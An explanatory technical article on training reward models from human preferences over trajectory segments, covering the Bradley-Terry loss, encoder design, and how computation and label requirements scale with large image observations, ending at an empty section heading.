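# Learning reward models from trajectory segments when observations and actions are large

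## What is a reward model learned from trajectory segments?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by trial and error. At every step the agent receives an observation (joint angles, a camera image, a piece of text) and outputs an action (motor commands, a button press, a token of text). The policy is the network that chooses the action. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the reward it collects over time.

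A reward model is a neural network fitted to human judgements of behaviour. The policy trains on its scores in place of a hand-written reward function, which for many tasks nobody knows how to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly matches the goal often produces behaviour that scores well without doing what anyone wanted. People find it much easier to pick the better of two attempts, and a reward model makes use of that ability.

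*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who independently proposed it in 2011 as preference-based reinforcement learning. "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" is a later term, now used more broadly. In 2017, Christiano's team at OpenAI and DeepMind got the method working with deep networks, and their set-up is still the usual starting point.

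### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues run three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software cuts pairs of trajectory segments, short runs of consecutive observations and actions, out of the resulting behaviour and shows them to a person as movie clips one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. The record of that choice is a preference label.
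3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the labels collected so far.

None of the three waits for the others, and the person judges less than 1% of what the agent does.

Collecting labels throughout training matters because an improving policy reaches situations that the early clips didn't show, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. When the team collected labels only at the start, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

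The loop looks much the same in recent work, although the judge is no longer always a person. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to supply the labels for a simulated robot arm. It alternates between training the reward model and training the policy.

### From a preference label to a loss

Written out, a trajectory segment is a sequence of $k$ observation-action pairs:

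$$\sigma = \big((o_0,a_0),(o_1,a_1),\dots,(o_{k-1},a_{k-1})\big)$$

The reward model $\hat r$ gives each pair a number, and the sum of the numbers is the segment's score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, then turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B:

$$\hat P[\sigma^A \succ \sigma^B] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^A_t,a^A_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^A_t,a^A_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^B_t,a^B_t)}$$

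Only the difference between the two sums matters here. Equal sums give a probability of one half, and a large lead for A pushes it towards one. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^A,\sigma^B,\mu)} \Big(\mu(A)\log \hat P[\sigma^A\succ\sigma^B] + \mu(B)\log \hat P[\sigma^B\succ\sigma^A]\Big)$$

$\mu$ assigns all the weight to the segment that the person chose, or half to each segment if there was a tie. The data excludes pairs that the person could not compare.

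For example, suppose a reward model predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the three steps of segment A, and 0.1, 0.0 and 0.4 for the three steps of segment B. The sums are 1.0 and 0.5, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is $e^{1.0}/(e^{1.0}+e^{0.5})$, or about 0.62. The loss is $-\ln 0.62$, or about 0.47, if the person preferred A, and about 0.97 if they preferred B.

In this example, the derivative of the loss is −0.38 with respect to each of A's three rewards and +0.38 with respect to each of B's. Training pushes the reward for every step of the winning clip up by the same amount, because the label doesn't show which step decided the comparison. The network can only learn which steps matter over many pairs, as similar steps appear in winning and losing clips.

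When the segments are equally long, adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the formula's result, so the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. Christiano's team therefore rescales the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the policy trains on them. They also assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the 0.62 above to 0.61. This correction has a larger effect when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. People misclick and misjudge even when the answer is obvious, and without the correction a single mistake on such a pair would produce a very large loss.

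Assmus, Zhang and Ying point out in *SP3O* (2026) that most work still assumes that people compare segments by their sums of per-step rewards. *UBP2* (2026), a method for choosing which segments to ask about, is a current example. The assumption is somewhat wrong because people also judge where a clip ends. If one clip shows an agent moving towards its goal and another shows an agent moving away, at the same average distance, the sums can tie, but a person will prefer the first. Assmus and colleagues add an estimate of the future reward from the final step to each segment's score, and then update the policy from the preferences without training a reward model. The appendix to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) addresses the same problem by instructing raters to judge only events that they witness in the clip, though it is unclear how far raters can follow this instruction.

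### Scoring each step, or reading the whole segment

The model described so far applies the same network to each step separately and adds up the results. Once trained, the network can score a step as soon as it happens, but it has to give the same reward to any two steps that look the same, whatever came before them.

A reward model that scores each step separately fails when the reward depends on history. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, showed this with small tasks. In one, the agent must pass through a key zone before a treasure zone gives any reward. The observation holds only the agent's position, so a per-step model cannot tell whether the agent has the key. Its mean squared error in predicting total reward was 7.8. Models built around an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries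 a memory vector from step to step, had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. The labels were total scores computed by a program, so the experiment shows what each architecture can represent but is not evidence about how people judge.

It also fails when one image does not show the full state of the environment. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a simple remedy, which is to stack the last few frames and treat them as one observation. If the relevant event happened before the earliest frame in the stack, the reward model needs a recurrent network or a transformer, which uses attention to relate the steps of a sequence.

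In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) replace the plain sum with a weighted one, $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$. The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on all steps up to $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, so one decisive moment can count for more than the rest. If every weight is one and $\hat r_t$ depends only on step $t$, this reduces to the standard model. They fitted three kinds of reward model to the same human labels, then used each to train agents from fixed datasets. The scores below are averages over the tasks in each group, and those for the robot arm are success rates in percent.

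| Tasks | True reward | Per-step model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Locomotion | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The gain in the mazes is large and appears in all four datasets. The locomotion average is less convincing, since most of the gap comes from one dataset for a hopping robot, where the transformer averaged 85 and the per-step model averaged 12, with huge variation between the per-step model's runs. On the two walking-robot datasets, the models score about the same. They also perform similarly on the robot arm, where the LSTM does slightly worse than the per-step model. Adding memory to a reward model therefore doesn't reliably improve results, and it makes sense to have a specific reason for doing it.

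Some newer models do not predict preferences from summed rewards. In *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model takes in a written instruction and two eight-frame robot videos. A small classifier at the end of the sequence uses both videos to predict which one better completes the task. A separate small network estimates task progress at each frame of the first video, and that estimate serves as the reward. The preference and the reward share only the vision-language model, with no Bradley-Terry formula linking them. Most of the comparisons come from automatic pairings, such as a successful attempt with a failed one, rather than from people.

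### What the 2017 experiments did

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Agents that learned from preferences never saw the true reward, which the team used to measure their performance. For comparison, the team trained some agents directly on the true reward, and others on labels from a program that preferred whichever segment had the higher true reward.

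The appendix to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* describes reward models for robots and for Atari games. The robot model took in a compact description of the robot's state together with its action, and had only two layers of 64 units. Segments lasted 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. The Atari model took in a stack of four 84-by-84-pixel frames, with no action. It had four convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, followed by a layer of 64 units and a single output. Segments lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. To keep the Atari network from overfitting, the researchers used several methods, including dropout, which switches off random units during training. In both domains, they normally averaged three reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of segments on which the three disagreed most. In some tasks, choosing pairs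 this way made performance worse.

With 700 human labels, the robot agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels from the program, they slightly outperformed those agents, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better. Raters on that task had instructions to prefer an upright robot, which turned out to be a useful hint.

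Atari was harder. With 5,500 human labels, the agents learned a good deal on most games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on a few. They beat ordinary reinforcement learning in the driving game Enduro because an agent exploring at random rarely passes a car, and raters rewarded any progress towards passing one. In Qbert they never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Each human-label result comes from a single run, so small differences between games do not mean much.

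The more striking demonstrations had no reward function to compare against. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons between two clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, counts each comparison as one bit of feedback. The evidence for success is video, but a backflip is easy enough to recognise.

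The team also tried single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks, but would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Raters also needed some time to work out what was going on in each very short clip, so the team chose roughly the shortest length at which rating time depended mainly on how long the clip was.

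### Encoder, embedding and reward head

The Atari reward model has a natural seam in it. Everything up to the 64-unit layer turns a stack of images into 64 numbers, and the last layer turns those 64 numbers into a reward. The first part is an encoder, the short vector it produces is an embedding, and the small network on top is the reward head. In symbols, with $x$ for the raw input:

$$h = f_\phi(x), \qquad \hat r = g_\psi(h)$$

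Here $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the weights of the encoder and the head. The head is often a single linear layer, $\hat r = w\cdot h + b$, which has 65 weights for a 64-number embedding. Reward models for language models usually have this shape too, with a language model as $f$ and one linear layer as $g$ (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*).

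Christiano's team trained the encoder and head together, from random weights, on preference labels alone. The encoder can also come from another source. It is frozen if its weights stay fixed while the labels train only the head, and fine-tuned if it starts from weights learned on other data and the labels continue to adjust them.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses frozen encoders for a robot reward model. DINOv2, an image encoder, turns each camera frame into an embedding, and a text encoder turns the instruction into 384 numbers. The only trained part is a small transformer that takes in the sequence of embeddings and outputs a reward for each frame. It learns from demonstrations by predicting how much of the task is complete, not from preference labels, but *ReWiND* combines frozen encoders with a small trained model in the same way. It also shows that the choice of encoder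 is separate from the choice between per-step and whole-segment scoring, since its image encoder processes one frame at a time and the transformer processes the history.

When the encoder is frozen, a head that scores each step separately must give the same reward to two observations that have the same embedding, however many labels people provide.

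## What grows when observations and actions get larger?

The case for an encoder rests on the raw input being expensive, so it helps to count it. If an observation holds $d_o$ numbers and an action holds $d_a$, a trajectory segment of $k$ steps holds

$$k\,(d_o+d_a)$$

numbers, and a comparison between two segments holds twice that. The table works this out for three agents.

| Agent | Numbers per observation | Numbers per action | Steps | Numbers per segment |
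|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker | 17 | 6 | 50 | 1,150 |
| Atari game | 28,224 | none | 25 | 705,600 |
| Robot with three cameras | 451,584 | 14 | 50 | 22.6 million |

The walker is a standard two-legged simulated robot, and its observation lists joint angles and velocities. The Atari row uses the 2017 set-up, with 84 × 84 × 4 numbers per observation. The two-armed robot is an invented but ordinary example. It has three colour cameras that each produce images of 224 × 224 pixels, a size that many image encoders take as input.

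The Atari total overstates how much there is to learn from, because consecutive stacks share three of their four frames. The 25 stacks contain only 28 different frames, or 197,568 distinct pixels. A program can store each frame once and rebuild the stacks when needed, but the network still has to process all 705,600 numbers because each stack goes through it separately.

Nearly all of the growth is in the observations. The robot's action is roughly twice the size of the walker's, but its observation is more than 26,000 times larger.

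### Weights, computation and memory

A bigger input does not always need a bigger network. A reward model that scores each step separately uses the same weights for a segment of 5 steps as for one of 500. The number of weights in a convolutional layer doesn't depend on image size either, since the layer slides the same small filters across the whole image. The four convolutional layers of the Atari reward model in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* have about 14,000 weights in total, and would have the same number on a 224-by-224 image.

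The exception is the dense layer that comes next, where every unit connects to every output of the last convolution. It has about 50,000 weights for an 84 by 84 image and would have about 984,000 for a 224 by 224 image, if the convolutions add no padding at the edges. Many newer image networks average over positions before this layer, so its number of weights doesn't depend on image size.

The computation needed to score each step does grow. The Atari model uses about 3.2 million multiplications per step, and it would use about 30 million with 224-by-224 frames. The same team's small two-layer network for simulated robots uses about 5,600 per step of the walker. ResNet-18, a small image network by current standards, uses about 1.8 billion for a single 224-by-224 colour image. Scoring one step of the three-camera robot with ResNet-18 therefore takes roughly a million times as many multiplications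 as scoring one step of the walker with the two-layer network.

Memory use grows as well, because training has to keep the output of every layer until the backward pass, which computes how to change each weight. The Atari model produces about 15,000 of these numbers per step. A batch of 64 comparisons contains 3,200 steps, so it needs about 190 MB, or about 1.8 GB with the larger frames. In principle, a per-step model can avoid most of this memory use. Every step in a segment receives the same gradient, so a program can compute the two sums first and then run the backward pass one step at a time, though this requires a second forward pass.

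The number of weights does grow very large if a dense network takes in the whole segment as one long vector. With 256 units in the first layer, that layer alone needs 181 million weights for an Atari segment and 5.8 billion for the robot's segment. If an encoder first turns each Atari step into a 64-number embedding, the segment shrinks to 1,600 numbers and the layer to 410,000 weights.

Transformers avoid that problem, but their attention compares every step with every other step, so its computation grows with the square of $k$. There are 625 pairs for 25 steps, 2,500 for 50 and 250,000 for 500. With one embedding per step and segments of a second or two, this computation is negligible compared with encoding the images. It becomes a serious problem when the transformer receives each image as a grid of patches. At 16 by 16 pixels per patch, the three-camera robot produces 588 patches per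 step and 29,400 per 50-step segment, which makes about 860 million pairs.

One million stacked Atari observations take 28 GB of storage at one byte per pixel. The same steps take 0.26 GB as embeddings of 64 four-byte numbers, which is 110 times less. Storing each raw frame only once reduces the 28 GB to 7 GB, which is still 28 times the size of the embeddings. In raw form, a million steps take 0.09 GB for the walker and about 450 GB for the three-camera robot.

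### How often the reward model has to run

These figures are for one pass through one reward model, but training takes far more passes than the number of labels suggests. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the reward model typically processed one comparison for every ten steps the agent played. Over a run of 50 million steps, it processed about 5 million comparisons, reusing the same few thousand labels. Each comparison contains 50 steps, so training the reward model meant scoring about 250 million steps, five times as many as the agent played.

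This was still affordable with small images and a small network. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* estimates that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25, for a day on a single graphics processor (GPU). About five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost $36.

Averaging an ensemble of three reward models triples the computation needed for training and scoring. The 2017 team also used all three to score ten candidate pairs for every pair a person judged. This adds 1,500 step scorings per label, which is small compared with the 250 million above.

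Researchers disagree about how much computation and memory an ensemble needs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes training several models as computationally intensive, especially when the reward network is large, and proposes a Bayesian method that needs less computation. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports only a modest increase in running time, but a potentially large increase in memory use if every model stays on the GPU.

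Metz and colleagues used small dense networks as reward models, and most of their tasks were limited by the CPU, not the GPU. An ensemble of large image networks would need much more GPU computation. Even with small networks, they saved weights and computation by using Masksembles, which imitates four models by switching different, overlapping sets of units on and off inside one network.

**Rescoring old experience.** The 2017 agents learned with on-policy algorithms, which train on fresh experience and then discard it. This suits a changing reward model, because no outdated rewards remain in use, but it wastes a lot of experience. Off-policy algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on them many times, but the stored rewards go out of date as soon as the reward model changes.

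Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) solved this in *PEBBLE* by recomputing every reward in the replay buffer whenever new labels change the reward model. This significantly improved performance on a simulated four-legged robot with 1,400 labels generated by a program. The full method also lets the agent explore before anyone gives feedback. In three walking and running tasks, it matched the same off-policy algorithm trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm, but it did not match that algorithm trained on the true reward, even with more labels.

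The cost of rescoring depends on how often the reward model changes. Suppose that it changes every $F$ steps, for $n$ sessions of feedback, and that the buffer keeps everything. The first rescoring covers $F$ steps, the second $2F$, and so on, which adds up to

$$F+2F+\dots+nF = \frac{F\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

The total number of rescored steps grows with the square of the number of sessions. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, lists settings that show the range. The walker has 10 sessions, one every 20,000 steps, so the program rescores 1.1 million steps in total. The robot-arm tasks with the largest budget have 200 sessions, one every 5,000 steps, so the program rescores about 100 million steps in a run of one million. With three reward models, that is 300 million scorings.

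The B-Pref reward models are dense networks that need about 140,000 multiplications per step, so even 300 million scorings take little computation. If the robot had three cameras and each reward model contained its own ResNet-18, the same schedule would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation. Training would also require reading about 45 terabytes of pixels from storage. However, two hundred sessions are realistic only when a program supplies the labels. In the PEBBLE experiments with human trainers, Lee and colleagues used between 50 and 200 labels per behaviour.

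In the robot-arm tasks, rescoring the whole buffer takes less computation than scoring each stored step when the algorithm draws it. The algorithm draws 512 stored steps per update. With one update per step of experience, scoring steps as they are drawn would require 512 million scorings from each reward model over a million steps, compared with 100 million for rescoring the buffer.

**Comparing raw observations.** Some methods also measure distances between observations, and each distance takes more computation as $d_o$ grows. During its initial exploration phase, PEBBLE rewards the agent for reaching states far from earlier ones, and it finds the nearest earlier states by comparing against the whole buffer. Each comparison involves 17 numbers for the walker and 28,224 for a stack of Atari frames.

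One B-Pref method for choosing which pairs of segments to label joins all the states of both segments into one vector and looks for pairs whose vectors are far apart. The vector has 1,700 numbers for the walker and would have 1.4 million for Atari. Even with compact observations, Lee and colleagues found that this method slowed down the selection and worked no better than choosing pairs at random.

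With shorter segments, each comparison has fewer steps to score and the joined vectors are shorter, but rescoring the replay buffer and measuring distances between single states take no less computation. *VLM-AR3L* (2026), which uses a vision-language model as the judge, sets the segment length to a single step because such models are less reliable when they judge several images at once. However, in PEBBLE's test on the four-legged robot, the agent learned better from longer segments than from single steps, probably because a longer clip gives the judge more context.

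### Ways to feed in the action

Actions are much smaller than observations, which makes the two hard to combine. In the three-camera example, each unit in a dense layer that takes one raw step as input would have 14 connections to the action and 451,584 to the pixels.

If the agent chooses from a fixed list, the usual format for an action is a one-hot code, a vector with one position per possible action that holds a one for the chosen action and zeros elsewhere. An Atari joystick has 18 possible actions, so its code has 18 numbers. For a language model, which chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, a table of learned vectors replaces the one-hot code. Motor commands are already a short vector of continuous values and need only rescaling.

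A convolutional layer expects a grid, so it cannot take an 18-number action vector directly. The reward model in *MORAL* (2022) uses a linear layer to expand the one-hot action vector to as many numbers as the image has, then reshapes the result and stacks it onto the image as extra channels. This lets every later layer combine the action with the image, but it doubles the input size. For a stack of Atari frames with 18 possible actions, the linear layer would have about 508,000 weights, roughly eight times as many as the whole 2017 reward model.

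Adding the action after the encoder takes much less compute. In the image version of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), an encoder turns the image into features, and a small network takes in those features, the action vector and the output of a hand-written prior reward. With 64 features and 14 action numbers, the action makes up 18% of their combined length, compared with 0.003% if it is added before the encoder.

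Some robot policies output a chunk of several future actions at once, so a single decision can involve many more numbers. *ACWM-RM* (Hong, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is the closest example among reward models. It scores videos from a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's camera would show after a given series of actions, rather than an agent's behaviour. But its input has the same form: a short video and a chunk of 12 actions with 14 numbers each (168 in total).

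Hong and colleagues pass the video frames through a frozen encoder. They then project the seven numbers that describe each arm's action at each step to a vector as wide as those for the image patches, and feed all of these vectors into one network.

The last option is to leave the action out. The 2017 Atari reward model did this, as did the one in Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Zhou and Biyik also use rewards that depend only on the state. Such a model can't reward two actions differently if the observation is the same. This is often harmless because an action's effect usually shows up in the next observation, so the reward arrives one step later.

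Leaving actions out of the reward model matters when an action has no visible effect. The standard reward functions for simulated robots penalise large motor forces. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties from their tasks because the raters could not see the forces in video clips. A reward model without actions could not have learned the penalties, but neither could any other model trained on the raters' judgments.

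ACWM-RM needs actions as input to learn from all of its training data. About 156,000 of its 506,000 pairs show the same real video twice, once with the recorded actions and once with altered ones. A model without action inputs would give both the same score and learn nothing from them. A reward model therefore needs the action only when the judge's choice depends on something that only the action reveals.

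### Why many benchmarks do not show the problem

Much research on learning from preferences uses tasks like the walker, where none of these requirements is large. Kaufmann and colleagues note that many typical benchmarks are simulated control tasks in which the reward model receives the true state in compact form.

B-Pref deliberately uses proprioceptive inputs, meaning measurements of the robot's own body such as joint positions, for its four tasks. Lee and colleagues explain that learning from images would add other problems, such as learning a good representation, and they list images as a topic for future work. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare ways of choosing queries and coping with labelling mistakes. It also kept the experiments small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

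The convention was still in use in 2025, when Metz and colleagues compared six types of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, on ten tasks: six simulated walking or swimming robots, one robot arm and three driving scenarios. Their reward models for the simulated robots were dense networks with six layers of 256 units. Each dataset had 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps. A dataset of that size takes about 46 MB for the walker, whereas the same number of segments from the three-camera robot would take about 226 GB.

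Results from these benchmarks can still be useful for studying label noise or query selection, but they are weak evidence about whether a method stays practical to run with images. They also can't show the benefit of an encoder, because the inputs are already small. One step of the walker has 23 numbers, so a 64-number embedding would make the input almost three times as large. Zhou and Biyik test their method on one collection of datasets with compact states and another with images.

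## Does a larger input also need more human labels?

Every pass through the reward model takes more computation when observations are larger, but a preference label still carries at most one bit, whether each segment holds 1,150 numbers or 22.6 million.

A label usually carries much less than one bit of information about the reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) explains that a label can be hard to predict and still be almost uninformative. Suppose two candidate reward functions are equally plausible, and one gives segment A a 62% chance of winning while the other gives it 38%. Overall, the outcome is a coin toss, with an entropy of one bit. Someone who knew the right reward function would still face 0.96 bits of uncertainty about the person's answer, so the answer reveals only 0.04 bits about which function is right.

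The 5,500 human labels used to train each Atari agent in 2017 held at most 5,500 bits of information, while the reward model had about 64,000 weights. That is too little information to determine every weight independently, but many of the agents still learned. Whether a larger input needs more labels depends on how many independent quantities the labels have to determine.

### The bound for a linear reward

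The clearest mathematical answer is for a reward that is linear in features known in advance. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that a fixed function $\phi$ turns each observation-action pair into $d$ numbers, and that the true reward is $\theta^*\cdot\phi$ for some unknown weights $\theta^*$. This matches a frozen encoder with a linear reward head. If people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, then fitting the weights to $n$ labels with the usual loss gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

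$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side measures error in a particular way. Let $x_i$ be the difference between the summed features of the two segments in comparison $i$. Then

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot x_i\big)^2,$$

which is the average squared error in the predicted score gap, over the pairs that people compared. Since each segment enters as a sum, $d$ doesn't grow with the length of the segment.

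The number of labels $n$ has to grow in proportion to the number of features $d$ to keep the right side fixed. By this bound, 512 features need eight times as many labels as 64, or 7.7 times with the logarithm included at 95% confidence. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, whatever $d$ is.

By the same arithmetic, a linear reward on the 28,224 numbers in a stack of Atari frames would need 441 times as many labels as one on a 64-number embedding. At the pace of the 2017 raters, 1,000 labels take just under an hour and 441,000 take about 400 hours.

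However, this is an upper bound on the error, so a particular task may need far fewer labels. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound, with the same $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate, on how much performance the resulting policy loses. For some choices of features, no method can beat that rate in the worst case. A better algorithm therefore can't remove the dependence on $d$ in general, though the dependence can disappear on easier tasks.

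The constant $C$ can also be large. If the features have length at most $L$ and the weights at most $B$, it contains the factor $2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB}$, which is about 5 when $LB=1$ and about 150 when $LB=5$. The factor grows because nearly everyone gives the same answer when one segment is far better than the other, so the labels provide little information about the size of the gap.

The choice of pairs also affects how many labels are needed. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites a result in which the number of labels depends on the margin between options and on how well the comparisons connect them. If people never compare options in one group with options in another, and the groups share no features, no number of labels can show which group is better.

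### Is raw size the right *d*?

Copying each of 64 features eight times gives 512 features, but the copies always change together, so there are still only 64 independent quantities to estimate from the labels. Images are partly redundant in the same way, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and consecutive stacks of Atari frames overlap. Zhu and colleagues similarly remark that in language models, the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually occupy only a small part of the available space.

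Other inputs vary independently but have no effect on the reward. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study a linear reward in which only $k$ of the $d$ features matter and nobody knows which. The best achievable error rate falls from $d/n$ to

$$\frac{k}{n}\log\frac{d}{k}.$$

These rates are for squared error, so $d/n$ here corresponds to $\sqrt{d/n}$ above. With ten relevant features, and ignoring constants, going from 64 features to 512 takes 2.1 times as many labels rather than eight times as many. Going from 64 to 28,224 takes 4.3 times as many rather than 441. Adding a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values pushes useless weights towards zero, and this simple method comes close to the rate under mild conditions on how the features correlate. In experiments on synthetic data and on preference data for language models,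 Yao and colleagues found that methods of this kind needed significantly fewer labels.

This doesn't apply to raw pixels, though. In Pong, which pixels matter depends on where the ball is, so no fixed set of ten pixels determines the reward. The network first has to learn to compute the relevant quantity from the pixels, and it may need labels for that too.

### When the network has to find the feature

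Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse about the simplest case of this problem, known as a single-index model. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the reward depends on it only through one weighted sum:

$$r^*(x)=\sigma^*(\theta^*\cdot x)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is a hidden direction in the input space, and $\sigma^*$ is an unknown polynomial with a maximum value. Each label is a numeric score equal to the true reward plus bounded random noise, and it can carry more information than a comparison.

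The reward model has two layers, an encoder and a linear reward head, and labels train both in two stages. In the first stage, the encoder's weights turn towards $\theta^*$, and samples with high scores count exponentially more. The second stage freezes the encoder and fits the head's weights to new samples by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

A random starting direction overlaps with $\theta^*$ by only about $1/\sqrt d$. That is 0.125 for 64 inputs and 0.006 for 28,224, so the training signal is very faint at first. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of the first-layer units find the hidden direction anyway. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples they need to get started grows at most as

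$$d^{\max(p-1,\,1)}.$$

The number $p$, called the generative exponent, is the lowest degree of polynomial signal that any transformation of the labels can reveal. For a non-constant polynomial with a maximum, $p$ is always 1 or 2. Such a polynomial falls without limit on both sides, so very low scores occur only when $\theta^*\cdot x$ is far from zero, which shows up as a degree-two signal. The number of samples needed therefore grows in proportion to $d$.

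The exponential weighting makes this rate possible. For the reward $-u^4+6u^2-3$, where $u=\theta^*\cdot x$, the plain correlation with the input has no signal below degree four, so standard training would need samples in proportion to $d^3$. Increasing the input dimension $d$ from 64 to 512 would then take 512 times as many samples instead of eight times as many.

Even when the reward depends on a single direction in the input, a network that has to search the whole input for that direction needs a number of labels proportional to the input's raw size. This is the same scaling as for $d$ known features.

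The second half of the analysis covers the resulting policy, which picks $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}$ times its probability under a reference policy, so a lower temperature $\beta$ concentrates it on the highest predicted rewards. Higuchi and colleagues bound the gap in true reward between this policy and a target policy of the same form that uses the true reward. Part of the gap comes from a difference between the two policies' temperatures and from a restriction on the inputs that the proof requires. The rest is learning error, which shrinks with more units, better alignment with $\theta^*$ and more samples in the second stage.

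Raw $d$ doesn't appear explicitly in this second bound, although the bound's constants depend on the directions the first layer has found. The sampling term shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. Lowering $\beta$ makes the learning terms larger, because small errors on ordinary inputs can become large errors where the policy concentrates.

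Camera images are far from meeting these assumptions. Independent Gaussian inputs have no redundancy, so each of the $d$ numbers adds to the search. The result is still useful because it locates the dependence on raw size mainly in finding the feature, which an encoder trained without human labels could do beforehand.

### Padding the input with noise

*Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2025) tested irrelevant inputs directly. The experiments added random numbers, redrawn at each step, to the compact states of simulated robot tasks, so that noise made up as much as 95% of the state. At 90% noise, a running robot's state grows from 17 numbers to 171. A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels.

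The R2N method starts by randomly cutting 80% of the connections from the inputs to the reward model's first layer. After every 100 updates, it removes the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number where the loss has the steepest gradient. It also prunes and regrows the input connections of the policy and of the networks that estimate future reward. The table shows average scores for the running robot, out of a possible 1,000, after training with 1,000 labels. PEBBLE is the off-policy method from 2021 that R2N builds on.

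| Share of noise in the state | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with R2N |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 765 | 710 |
| 50% | 678 | 737 |
| 70% | 474 | 598 |
| 90% | 238 | 385 |
| 95% | 109 | 280 |

Noise lowers the final score, and R2N recovers part of the loss, with a statistically significant gain from 70% noise upwards. A shortage of labels explains little of the loss. At 90% noise, PEBBLE scored 176 with 100 labels, 238 with 1,000 and 277 with 10,000, while R2N scored 373 with 100. Under the linear bound, a state ten times larger should need about ten times as many labels, but PEBBLE with ten times the labels still scored far below the 765 it reached without noise.

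One reason is that the noise also interferes with the policy, which receives the same padded state. At 90% noise, pruning only the reward model raised the score from 238 to 265, an increase within the variation between runs. Pruning only the policy and its value networks raised it to 327, and pruning everything raised it to 385, so most of the benefit depends on changes outside the reward model.

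It's also unclear how much R2N gains from finding the right inputs. Its reward model ends up with more connections to the real features than to the noise. However, cutting 80% of the input connections at random and never regrowing any gave a final score of 377 on the same task, close to R2N's 385, though learning was slower. The choice of connections mattered more on the harder task of getting a humanoid robot to stand, where R2N scored 155 and the fixed random cut scored 81. The penalty on absolute weights, which is nearly optimal in Yao and colleagues' linear setting, scored 240 on the running robot, no better than PEBBLE alone. Muslimani and colleagues applied this penalty only to the reward model.

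Another of their tests changed the content of the input but not its size. They drew the noise from the distributions of the real features so that it looked like real input. With 4,000 labels and an input of 171 numbers, 90% of them noise, this lowered PEBBLE's score from 263 to 94 and R2N's from 434 to 220.

### Accurate predictions and bad policies

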